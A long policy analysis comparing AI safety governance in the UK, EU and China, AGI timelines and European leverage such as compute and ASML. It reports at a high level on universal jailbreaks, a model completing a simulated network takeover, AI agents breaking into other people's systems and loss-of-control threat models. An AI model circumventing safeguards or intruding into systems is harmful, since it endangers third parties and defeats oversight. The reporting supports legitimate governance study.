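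The UK government created the institute in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name signalled less interest in bias and more in crime and national security, but the institute kept its research on loss of control. It has reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its advertised research salaries have reached about £145,000, which is well above normal civil service pay but well below what a frontier developer can offer.

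### What the institute has tested and what developers changed

AISI has no legal power over developers, who let it test their models voluntarily. Developers benefit because the institute works with British security agencies and defence scientists, who know things about pathogens and cyberattacks that a company can't easily learn. A clean result from a government test also persuades more people than one from a company's own tests.

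By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of that month says models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had also found universal jailbreaks (methods that get a model to answer a whole range of forbidden questions) in every system they tried, though jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For questions about biological weapons, experts needed ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

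In April 2026 the institute published results for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public. In three of ten attempts, Mythos completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. No earlier model had completed it. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-protected one.

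The clearest cases of influence come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI trained its filters or enforced its policies. Anthropic said that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

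This is better evidence than OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives for the EU, because both companies name a finding and a change they made because of it. The changes also protect people everywhere. But these are the companies' own accounts, and the changes are to filters against misuse, which are fairly cheap to improve. Neither company says it delayed a release or retrained a model because the institute feared that humans could lose control of it. So the institute can get developers to fix flaws they would want to fix anyway, but there is no public evidence yet that it can get them to do something expensive.

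### The limits of consent

Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should test their models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of them had not given the UK AI Safety Institute access to do so. Access has improved a lot since, but developers can still decide which version to share and how many days the testers get.

The US government can also obstruct this work. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic, on its face, excluded British evaluators along with other foreigners. Publication can be limited too. When the institute released its first results in May 2024, it identified the five models by colour instead of name. A researcher there may know about a serious flaw and be unable to tell the public which company's model has it.

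A law could fix some of this. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and in November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still lists no frontier AI bill. More than 100 MPs and peers had backed a campaign for such rules by the end of 2025. But ministers want American investment, and the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration. The UK also has less than a sixth of the EU's population, so a developer that disliked the law could leave the UK more easily than the EU.

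Compared directly, London has more evaluators and Brussels has the powers:

| | AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Just over 40 in the safety unit |
| How it gets a model | The developer agrees | The Commission can require access |
| Tests so far | More than 30 models by December 2025 | None announced by early December 2026 |
| After a bad result | It tells the developer and may publish | The Commission can demand changes, impose fines or restrict the model in the EU |

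London is the better choice for someone who can build evaluations and wants to use them on unreleased models next year. A lawyer who can run an investigation would be wasted there but could be valuable in Brussels.

AISI and the AI Office can also use each other's work. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and both bodies belong to an international network that compares evaluation methods. If the AI Office adopts a test designed at AISI, it can require the test even of a developer that would have refused AISI. This is a good argument for AISI even for people who think that only binding rules will matter, but it holds only if someone in Brussels can run the test and defend its results.

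European researchers can benefit from British money without moving. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

### Who makes the rules in China

In China, the Communist Party leadership sets the direction and government bodies write the detailed rules. The most important body for chatbots is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content. The industry ministry oversees much of the work on technical standards, and the science ministry deals with research ethics. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but later plans did not.

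China's main binding rules for developers are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, it needs the regulator's approval before launching a chatbot, which the EU does not require.

The regulator mostly checks what models say. Under the accompanying technical standard, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions sampled from a second bank. The risks covered include discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that undermines the state. Other rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. A chatbot could meet all these requirements and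 still help a competent biologist make a pathogen.

The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese developer that uses its best model only for its own research therefore falls into much the same gap as an American developer does under the AI Act.

Chinese policy addresses catastrophic risks mainly in non-binding documents. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and AI assistance with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specify which tests developers must run. Chinese experts can build on these documents because officials have already accepted that the risks exist.

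### Safety bodies, promises and models

China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which first appeared publicly in Paris in February 2025. It mostly represents China in discussions abroad. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and government-linked institutes, and does not have a large team of its own to test models.

Much of the technical work happens in its member organisations. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as biological misuse and self-replication. None crossed the framework's "red lines", though several entered the zone that calls for stronger safeguards.

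Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to have safety teams, to test their models by attacking them and to be more open about risks. The commitments don't set a level of danger at which a company would withhold a model, and outsiders have no good way to check whether the companies keep them.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. With a seven-month gap, a dangerous capability found in California would probably exist in China within a year.

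Safeguards seem to lag further behind. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The center is part of a government that wants buyers to prefer American AI, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and try to remove the safeguards.

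### The US–China dialogue

The Chinese and US governments have started to talk about some of these dangers. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September 2026 that they had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

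American AI agents broke into other people's systems over the summer, which shows why such a channel is useful. If they had got into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the break-in was an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

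A phone line alone won't be enough. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system that makes its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. They have not said publicly what counts as an incident. People who have worked on the EU rules could help, since the AI Act already defines a serious incident and the Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by severity. American or Chinese officials could borrow from both without including Europe in their talks.

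The United States and China both wanted more than a hotline from their November talks. In a 10 November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a piece from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, sets out the Chinese side's hopes. It calls for the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk and how quickly each must report a model that escapes control, with consequences for failing to report, and for more countries to have a voice.

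After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go beyond the promise Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's account mentions only keeping AI under human control, with no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

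It is unclear whether the promised second round of the dialogue has taken place. UDN said both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, but no other report seems to give it. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. The leaders next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

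Neither the EU nor the UK takes part in the dialogue. China may want more countries to be heard, but Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The EU does have its own talks with Washington about China, which resumed in Brussels in early December after a gap of more than two years. The American summary in El Balad's *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل* mentions economic security and foreign policy but not AI.

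McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The wider rivalry could also derail the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American limits on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the truce, and China threatened countermeasures in the week of the summit (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

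### What outsiders can and cannot do

A foreign safety researcher can't become a Chinese official, lobby lawmakers as they could in California, or run a public campaign. To open an office in China, foreign non-profits need a Chinese sponsor and must register with the police. The Cyberspace Administration publishes many draft rules for comment, and foreign companies and experts sometimes respond, but it rarely says which comments it accepted.

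Sharing research is the easiest way for safety researchers to have an effect in China. A good method for detecting deception in a model works on Chinese models too, and Chinese engineers can use it without a change in government policy. Researchers have to be careful about what they share, since some safety work also makes models more capable, and American export controls can apply to technical help as well as to chips.

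Translation helps people outside China. A Washington official who believes that China has no interest in AI safety will see little point in an agreement, and an accurate account of the Chinese framework could change that belief. Software now translates the text well enough, but few people can tell whether a document comes from a powerful ministry or from a professor with no influence on government.

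Unofficial dialogue, often called "track two", brings together academics and former officials who can explore ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have done this since 2023, with prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. According to the Wallstreetcn piece, its author had consulted core participants in US–China track-two talks, as well as a California state senator who suggested that his state could build trust with China before Washington does. This is some evidence that people close to the Chinese negotiators listen to these groups, but it doesn't show that anyone changed the agenda.

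The personal risks in China are serious. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, without making clear what that includes. Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, spent more than 1,000 days in detention from December 2018, in apparent retaliation for Canada's arrest of a Huawei executive. Local partners run greater risks, because they can't leave and no foreign embassy will ask for their release.

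Ties to China can also raise suspicion in the United States. American officials who apply for a security clearance must disclose close contacts with Chinese citizens. Between 2018 and 2022, US prosecutors pursued a number of scientists over their ties to China, then dropped several of the cases. Someone who may later want a job in US national security should get advice before living in China or accepting Chinese money.

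### Does China's importance outweigh the poor access?

80,000 Hours recommends China-related AI safety work to people with the right background. Supporters usually argue that very few people do it, even though China is the second centre of advanced AI. If a Chinese company builds a system it can't control, good rules in Brussels and Washington may not help.

Sceptics answer that few people work on China because there is little they can do. Suppose safety in China matters half as much as in the United States, effort there is a tenth as productive, and 20 people work on it, against 400 in the United States. One more person raises the effort by 5 per cent in China and 0.25 per cent in the United States, so the formula for comparing problems gives the two options equal value. Neglect can therefore make up for very poor access, but only up to a point. If a new rule in Beijing halved what outsiders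 can achieve, the American option would be worth twice as much. The formula also leaves out harm. A clumsy foreign project could make AI safety look like an American plan to slow China down, and Chinese researchers would have to deal with the consequences.

Supporters can reply that much of the work doesn't need Beijing's permission. An analyst in London who reads Chinese can correct mistakes in Western policy, and the incident channel will need people who understand both countries' reporting systems. This argument is persuasive for someone who already speaks Mandarin and has worked with Chinese institutions. A European policy graduate who doesn't speak Mandarin would need years of language study, and could be useful in Brussels or London long before finishing it.

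Chinese citizens have the best access. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, can test models and advise officials in ways that no foreigner can. Foreign funders will find it hard to support such people directly, because accepting foreign money can put them under suspicion and end their influence.

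## How soon and by whom advanced AI is built

Someone who hopes to write a new EU law is betting that the most important decisions about AI are still years away, because EU laws take years. A European who starts learning Mandarin now, or sets out to become an American citizen, is making much the same bet. The value of working on EU rules also depends on who builds the most advanced AI. The AI Act applies to models because companies sell them in Europe, so it loses most of its force if a government builds the decisive system in secret, or if a company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs European customers.

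### Slow and fast takeoff

The forum post *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* applies Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels Effect to two imagined futures. In the slow takeoff, private companies lead and each model is a little better than the last. All five conditions hold. In the fast takeoff, governments and a few companies race for a sudden breakthrough, as in the Manhattan Project, and the winner takes nearly everything. Three conditions then fail:

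- Market size: winning the race is worth more than all sales in Europe.
- Regulatory capacity: national governments use the Council to block EU rules that conflict with their interests, and the EU has no diplomatic tool strong enough to change a race between outside powers.
- Targets that can't move away: companies that EU rules slow down either leave or lose to rivals that have left.

The EU still wants to regulate in the fast case, and separate European versions are still expensive, but that isn't enough.

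The third failure is the least convincing. The leading developers are already outside Europe, and the Act still applies to them if they sell in Europe. They can avoid it only by giving up European customers, which is the first failure again. The second failure is mostly about governments. The Commission already has its powers over companies and can use them without another vote in the Council, but it has no comparable powers over the Pentagon. So the result assumes that states lead the race and that the winner can ignore Europe, and fast AI development doesn't imply either assumption.

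A commenter pointed out that executives and shareholders might become more worried about losing control as AI advances, and might welcome rules that made it safer at a reasonable cost. The author agreed that a fast takeoff does not imply the rest of the scenario, and explained that the post groups them to get two very distinct futures and simplify the analysis. The author added that a more thorough analysis would consider every combination.

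*AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, treats "Takeoff" and "Arms Race" as separate scenarios. In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate their own research, and governments may still coordinate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and put safety second, without a sudden jump in capability.

### What a company would do in a fast takeoff

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) cites a theoretical study that gives a 40 per cent chance of AI research automation compressing three years of progress into four months.

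Until that point, a private developer has good reason to care about Europe. According to an estimate in the same report, a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if spending keeps growing. American companies will need foreign customers to help pay for it.

Once the takeoff begins, a developer's incentive to obey EU rules changes. Suppose a developer earns €3 billion a year in the EU and values winning the race at €1 trillion. Four months of EU sales are worth €1 billion. If obeying an EU rule would lower the developer's chance of winning by more than a tenth of a percentage point, it would do better to give up those sales.

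But a company probably wouldn't have to abandon the European market. It could keep selling last year's model there, in full compliance, and use the new one only for its own research. It would keep its European revenue, and the takeoff would happen during internal use, the phase where the AI Act's reach is most doubtful. The forum post is therefore still roughly right about the EU's influence in a fast takeoff.

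The EU could still affect what state the company is in when the takeoff starts. A developer that has already secured its weights and learned to keep test agents off the internet won't undo that work in four months. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues that governments must build their capacity to act before a takeoff, because they can't build it during one.

### How long the EU takes to act

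The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. Other EU measures are much quicker:

| Measure | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New law, from proposal to enforcement | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, April 2021 to August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Amendment to a law | Digital Omnibus, November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 months |
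| Code of practice | Code for general-purpose models, September 2024 to July 2025 | 9 months |
| Guidelines | Guidelines on general-purpose models, April to July 2025 | 3 months |
| Binding promise from a company | TikTok Lite, April to August 2024 | 105 days |

The nine months for writing the Code start at the participants' first meeting and don't include the couple of months spent recruiting them. Updating part of the Code should take less time than writing it, but the Act sets no timetable for updates. If the Commission wants to change the compute threshold, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three.

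Amendments are probably harder to pass than the Omnibus suggests. Lawmakers had a deadline, because the high-risk rules were about to apply, and the main change was a delay that companies wanted. An amendment that put new duties on American developers would face far more resistance. Technical standards can take even longer. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline.

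Voting rules help a little, because AI regulation needs only a qualified majority in the Council, so one government can't stop it. Tax and foreign policy need unanimity. Negele and colleagues note that Hungary vetoed an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine, which forced the EU to find the money another way. The EU could therefore tighten a developer's safety duties over one country's objections, but that country could block a common position on an AI treaty.

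EU heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI only in late 2026, at an informal summit in Dublin, and plan to discuss it again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

### What the forecasts leave time for

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* is the fullest attempt to compare Europe's plans with AI timelines. For the paper, researchers at RAND, the Centre for Future Generations and several universities reviewed about 300 English-language sources between July and November 2025. They first compared existing forecasts, then examined whether a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas was likely to stop progress, and found no clear barrier. They concluded that AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, could plausibly arrive between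 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. This was a narrative review, in which researchers use their own judgment to weigh each source, so another team could easily arrive at a different date range.

One of their inputs is already out of date. They used a finding by METR, which tests AI agents, that the length of software tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. On that trend, agents would manage month-long tasks by 2031. But in spring 2026, METR estimated that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, or roughly three and a half doublings from 16. Agents would reach month-long tasks in early 2028 at the old pace, or in spring 2027 if the length doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June 2026. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours,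 and an agent that finishes half of its software projects is still well short of AGI.

The earliest predicted dates for advanced AI come from AI companies. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the odds that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement, and in September OpenAI set a target date for building an automated AI researcher. People at these companies see new models before anyone else does, but they also want to impress investors. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expect AGI a few years later. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 expect it much later, as did AI researchers in a large 2023 survey. The latest dates in Negele and colleagues' review come from Epoch AI's 2023 summary of mathematical models.

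The last column of the table assumes that the EU starts in December 2026 and works as fast as it did in the examples above.

| Forecast | What arrives | When | What the EU could finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without people | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Guidelines and settlements; by late 2027, a revised Code or a quick amendment |
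| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | The same, with a few months to spare |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 (median) | A new law, enforceable from March 2032 |
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030 to 2040 | Several amendments by 2030; a new law by 2032 |
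| AI researchers, 2023 | "High-level machine intelligence" | 50% by the 2040s | A new law and at least one full revision |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it arrives before 2100) | Several generations of law |
| Epoch AI's summary of models, 2023 | AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's | 2080 to 2090 (median) | Almost anything |

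These forecasts differ partly because they define advanced AI differently. In July 2026, the same site's forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028, four years before the system in the table. The two forecasts from 2023 were also made before AI could do most of what it can now. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is underestimating progress.

The table overstates what the EU can do in time, because a rule has to apply well before the AI arrives to affect how a company builds it. If a developer needs a year to change its training and testing, a rule meant to affect AI that arrives in March 2028 must be in place by March 2027. Only new guidelines and enforcement of the existing duties can meet that date. For a system that arrives in 2032, the EU would need a new law in force by 2031, and a law that took as long as the AI Act would miss that date even if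 work on it started now.

People who expect AGI within about two years should ignore new EU legislation, but they could still work on EU policy, because Article 55 of the AI Act already applies and someone at the AI Office can use it next month. US policy isn't obviously quicker. Congress is unlikely to pass a law on frontier AI in the next two years, though a president can act within a day. People who expect AGI in the late 2030s have time to work on a new EU law, and they can also wait to see whether the current one works.

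### If governments take over the leading projects

No government had taken over a leading AI company by early December 2026, but government control can grow in steps, and the AI Act's military exclusion matters more with each step.

The EU AI Act covers a model that a company sells to both an army and the public, as several companies do now. A company could also build a version solely for a defence ministry, which the Act would not cover even if a European army used it. The company would still have duties on the original model, so the EU would keep some influence over a military project that shares most of its staff and security with the civilian one.

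If the government takes over the whole project and stops selling to the public, that influence ends. Europe would have no product to restrict and no turnover on which to base a fine, and the AI Office would have nobody to question.

The exclusion also applies inside Europe, so the AI Office would have no more authority over a French or German military project than over an American one. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by an independent group of experts, covers topics from frontier access to robotics but excludes military AI. Researchers who think states will build the decisive systems will find few people in Brussels working on that scenario.

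It isn't clear that states will take over AI development. Negele and colleagues note that Chinese officials talk more about economic benefits than about winning a race. China's Politburo discussed AGI at a meeting that Xi chaired in April 2023, so its leaders know what is at stake, but their interest doesn't mean that they will nationalise AI development.

If states race to build advanced AI, safety would depend on treaties or deterrence. One proposal for deterrence is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each government threatens to sabotage a rival's project if the rival seems about to turn AGI into a weapon. Critics say that sabotage would be very hard to carry out and could make war more likely. The EU would neither make such a threat nor be its target, though it might help with a treaty.

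State control is already affecting Europe's access to advanced AI. GenAI Community's newsletter *The G7 AI Debate Is a Strategic Warning for Europe*, citing Reuters, reports that leaders at the 2026 G7 summit in Evian discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. In July, the Commission published a plan on AI and cybersecurity amid concern that its access to frontier models depends entirely on foreign powers. The plan contains nine measures and no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, describes the measures as mostly recommendations. That dependence gives the Commission another reason to hesitate before using its powers.

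### Europe's share of the world's computing power

Europe would have more say in a race to build advanced AI if it had more of the hardware. Negele and colleagues estimate that the EU has nearly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against about 75 per cent for the United States and 14 per cent for China. These figures are rough because the underlying data set covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines relative to private ones. Since most of the huge private clusters are American, the EU's true share may well be lower.

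A newer report gives a similar number. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Siemens chairman who advises the Commission on industrial AI, presented a plan on 30 November 2026 to raise Europe's share from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. He warned that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to speed up its adoption of AI, according to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. That deadline concerns competitiveness and isn't a forecast of AGI, although the Commission brought the report forward from March 2027 because AI was moving so fast (IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026)).

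To meet the target of tripling its share while the world's capacity grows fourfold, Europe would need twelve times its current capacity. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* cites a forecast in Snabe's report that two American data-centre sites will have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026. The EU's plans include seven "AI Gigafactories" for about €30 billion. In February 2026 the European Commission also launched a competition to fund a single European frontier model, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

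More computing power in Europe would let governments there test models without borrowing hardware from the companies they supervise, and would put some of the world's AI hardware where European inspectors can visit it. By itself, though, it would not do much for safety, and if Europe used it to train a frontier model, it would add another competitor to the AI race. For someone worried about catastrophic risks, a modest cluster for evaluations is easier to support than a tenfold expansion.

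### ASML and who controls its exports

Europe has a much stronger position in the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced processors. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own versions and failed. Negele and colleagues say that every advanced AI chip depends on these machines, with the partial exception of a Huawei chip.

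The EU has common rules on exports with military uses, but the Dutch government still decides on ASML's licences. The US government also has a lot of control, because ASML relies on American technology and an American laser division, and the US claims legal authority over foreign products made with American technology. American pressure led the Dutch government to stop EUV exports to China.

That ban has already used up much of the leverage over China. The Netherlands could restrict more of the older machines, but China might retaliate against European industry and spend even more on replacing them. Chinese factories already use older machines to make small numbers of fairly advanced chips. Huawei reportedly produced about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese companies imported around a million American ones in 2024.

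In theory, Europe could also put pressure on the United States by delaying deliveries of machines to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, or by refusing to service the machines it already has. Negele and colleagues call this an extreme scenario and don't recommend it. Europe depends on the United States for defence, cloud computing and energy, so the United States could hurt Europe at least as badly in return.

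Restricting ASML's sales would also take time to have an effect. A new machine affects chip production a year or more later, and chips already in data centres go on working. Withholding machines would therefore do almost nothing in a four-month takeoff, though ending servicing would cause trouble sooner. In a ten-year takeoff, ASML's monopoly could matter a great deal. Somebody has to work out in advance what Europe would ask for in return for using that monopoly, or not using it. A group of experts who advised the AI Office called for a clear assessment of the EU's leverage over the whole industry, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

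### Diplomacy among middle powers

Europe could bargain better if it joined with other countries that matter to AI but don't lead it. Negele and colleagues suggest the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. South Korea leads in the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools for making them. A joint threat from these countries and the Netherlands would be much harder to work around than one from the Netherlands alone. But Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, so they are no freer than Europe to make such a threat.

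Cooperation on safety is easier to arrange than a slowdown. In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)). The EU and these countries can share test results and agree on what to ask of developers, but they can't slow frontier development by themselves because nearly all of it takes place in the United States and China.

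Europe could make it easier for the United States and China to agree. A treaty that limits training runs would need a way to check what each side's data centres are doing, and neither government will trust the other's equipment. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that Europe develop methods for tracking hardware and keeping tamper-evident records, and offer them as a neutral broker. China may not see Europe as neutral, because Europe is a close American ally and already refuses to sell it chip-making machines, so the offer might be more credible with India as a partner.

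The think tank chose twenty policies that it expects to work in all five of its scenarios. The six it considers most urgent include AI safety research and hiring AI experts into government at near-industry pay. It puts promoting the Code of Practice abroad and building verification tools in its long-term group. Treating verification tools as a long-term priority makes sense only if a treaty is also a long way off, because the tools will take years to develop and governments will want them immediately after a serious accident.

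Negele and colleagues recommend that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Draghi's report on competitiveness and ideally delivered within six months. They argue that Europe would waste enormous sums if it acted before working out its priorities. But by their account, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations after a year. If a preparedness report were finished in mid-2027 and carried out at the same pace, most of its proposals would still be undone in 2028, when some people at the leading companies expect AI to be doing its own research.

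## What one more person or grant can add

One more person in Brussels could add a lot if few others are doing the work, even if the EU has only a few years left to influence how companies build advanced AI. Published counts of people doing this work range from about five to about a thousand because they count different things.

### How crowded EU work is

*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* gives the lowest count, about five full-time people from effective altruism. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* gives a newer figure, a guess that roughly two dozen people in or close to the movement worked inside the EU institutions in early 2026, across all causes. The Commission alone employs about 32,000 people.

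The two figures don't measure growth because they count different groups. The older one covers only AI and isn't limited to officials, while the newer one covers only officials and includes people who work on animal welfare or development aid. The newer figure also gives little information about AI staffing. Its source discusses animal welfare, AI safety, global health and biosecurity, and suggests that most of these have one or two people each. If the three areas other than AI safety have two each, about 18 of the 24 remain for AI safety and everything else, so AI safety may have many more than one or two people.

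Both figures also count only members of the effective altruism movement. A commenter who seems to have inside knowledge of the Commission replied that its health and environment departments had employed many idealists for decades, some of whom had never heard of effective altruism.

The size of the AI Office's safety unit, about 40 staff, is a better guide to how many people do the work. Some of them came from AI safety research. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz joined from Britain's AISI.

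In spring 2025, while experts were drafting the Code of Practice, at least one safety researcher rejected the claim that the field was neglected, writing on a forum that it would be easier to argue that AI safety was over-represented in the EU. Many safety organisations had supported the Code, and nearly all its chairs and vice-chairs were respected governance researchers. The person who had called the field neglected then offered a milder wording. The Commission appointed 13 experts to run the drafting and let about 1,000 participants comment (Euronews, 2025), so one more participant could not have added much.

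The AI Office's Scientific Panel drew similar interest, with more than 1,000 people applying for its 60 seats, according to the University of Hamburg (2026). The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who co-founded the safety organisations Apollo Research and FAR.AI respectively, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of the AI Act's Brussels Effect.

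The EU has plenty of safety researchers among its advisers but fewer staff who can turn their advice into demands that developers have to meet. Someone choosing between another advisory seat and a job in enforcement would probably add more in enforcement.

### Counts and money in the United States and Britain

One 2025 estimate, compiled from a list of organisations, put the number of people working full-time on non-technical AI safety worldwide at about 500, up from about 100 in 2022, with about 600 more in technical research. A reader replied that the list left out dozens of organisations. No published count seems to separate people in Washington from those in Brussels, so the evidence on where they work is indirect.

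AI policy training and jobs both seem scarcer in Brussels than in the United States. GovAI, which researches AI governance, had 74 people on its three-month fellowships in 2025, with groups in Washington and London but none in Brussels. Some of its alumni went on to the US Senate and AISI. When *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed nine AI policy jobs in September 2026, eight were in the United States and the ninth was with The Future Society, a non-profit hiring for its European team. One day's adverts are a tiny sample, but they suggest that someone leaving a job in Brussels would have fewer places to go.

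Many people work in the field in Washington, but independent scientists whom a congressional committee trusts may be rarer there than the size of the field suggests. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 102 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025. Industry supplied 37 per cent of them and universities 15 per cent, or about 15 people.

Britain has put more public money into technical work than the EU. Transformer gives the AI Office's funding as €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that Britain's AISI started with. In August 2025, AISI had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, while the whole AI Office had just over 125. Months earlier, the German MEP Axel Voss argued that the Office's safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them.

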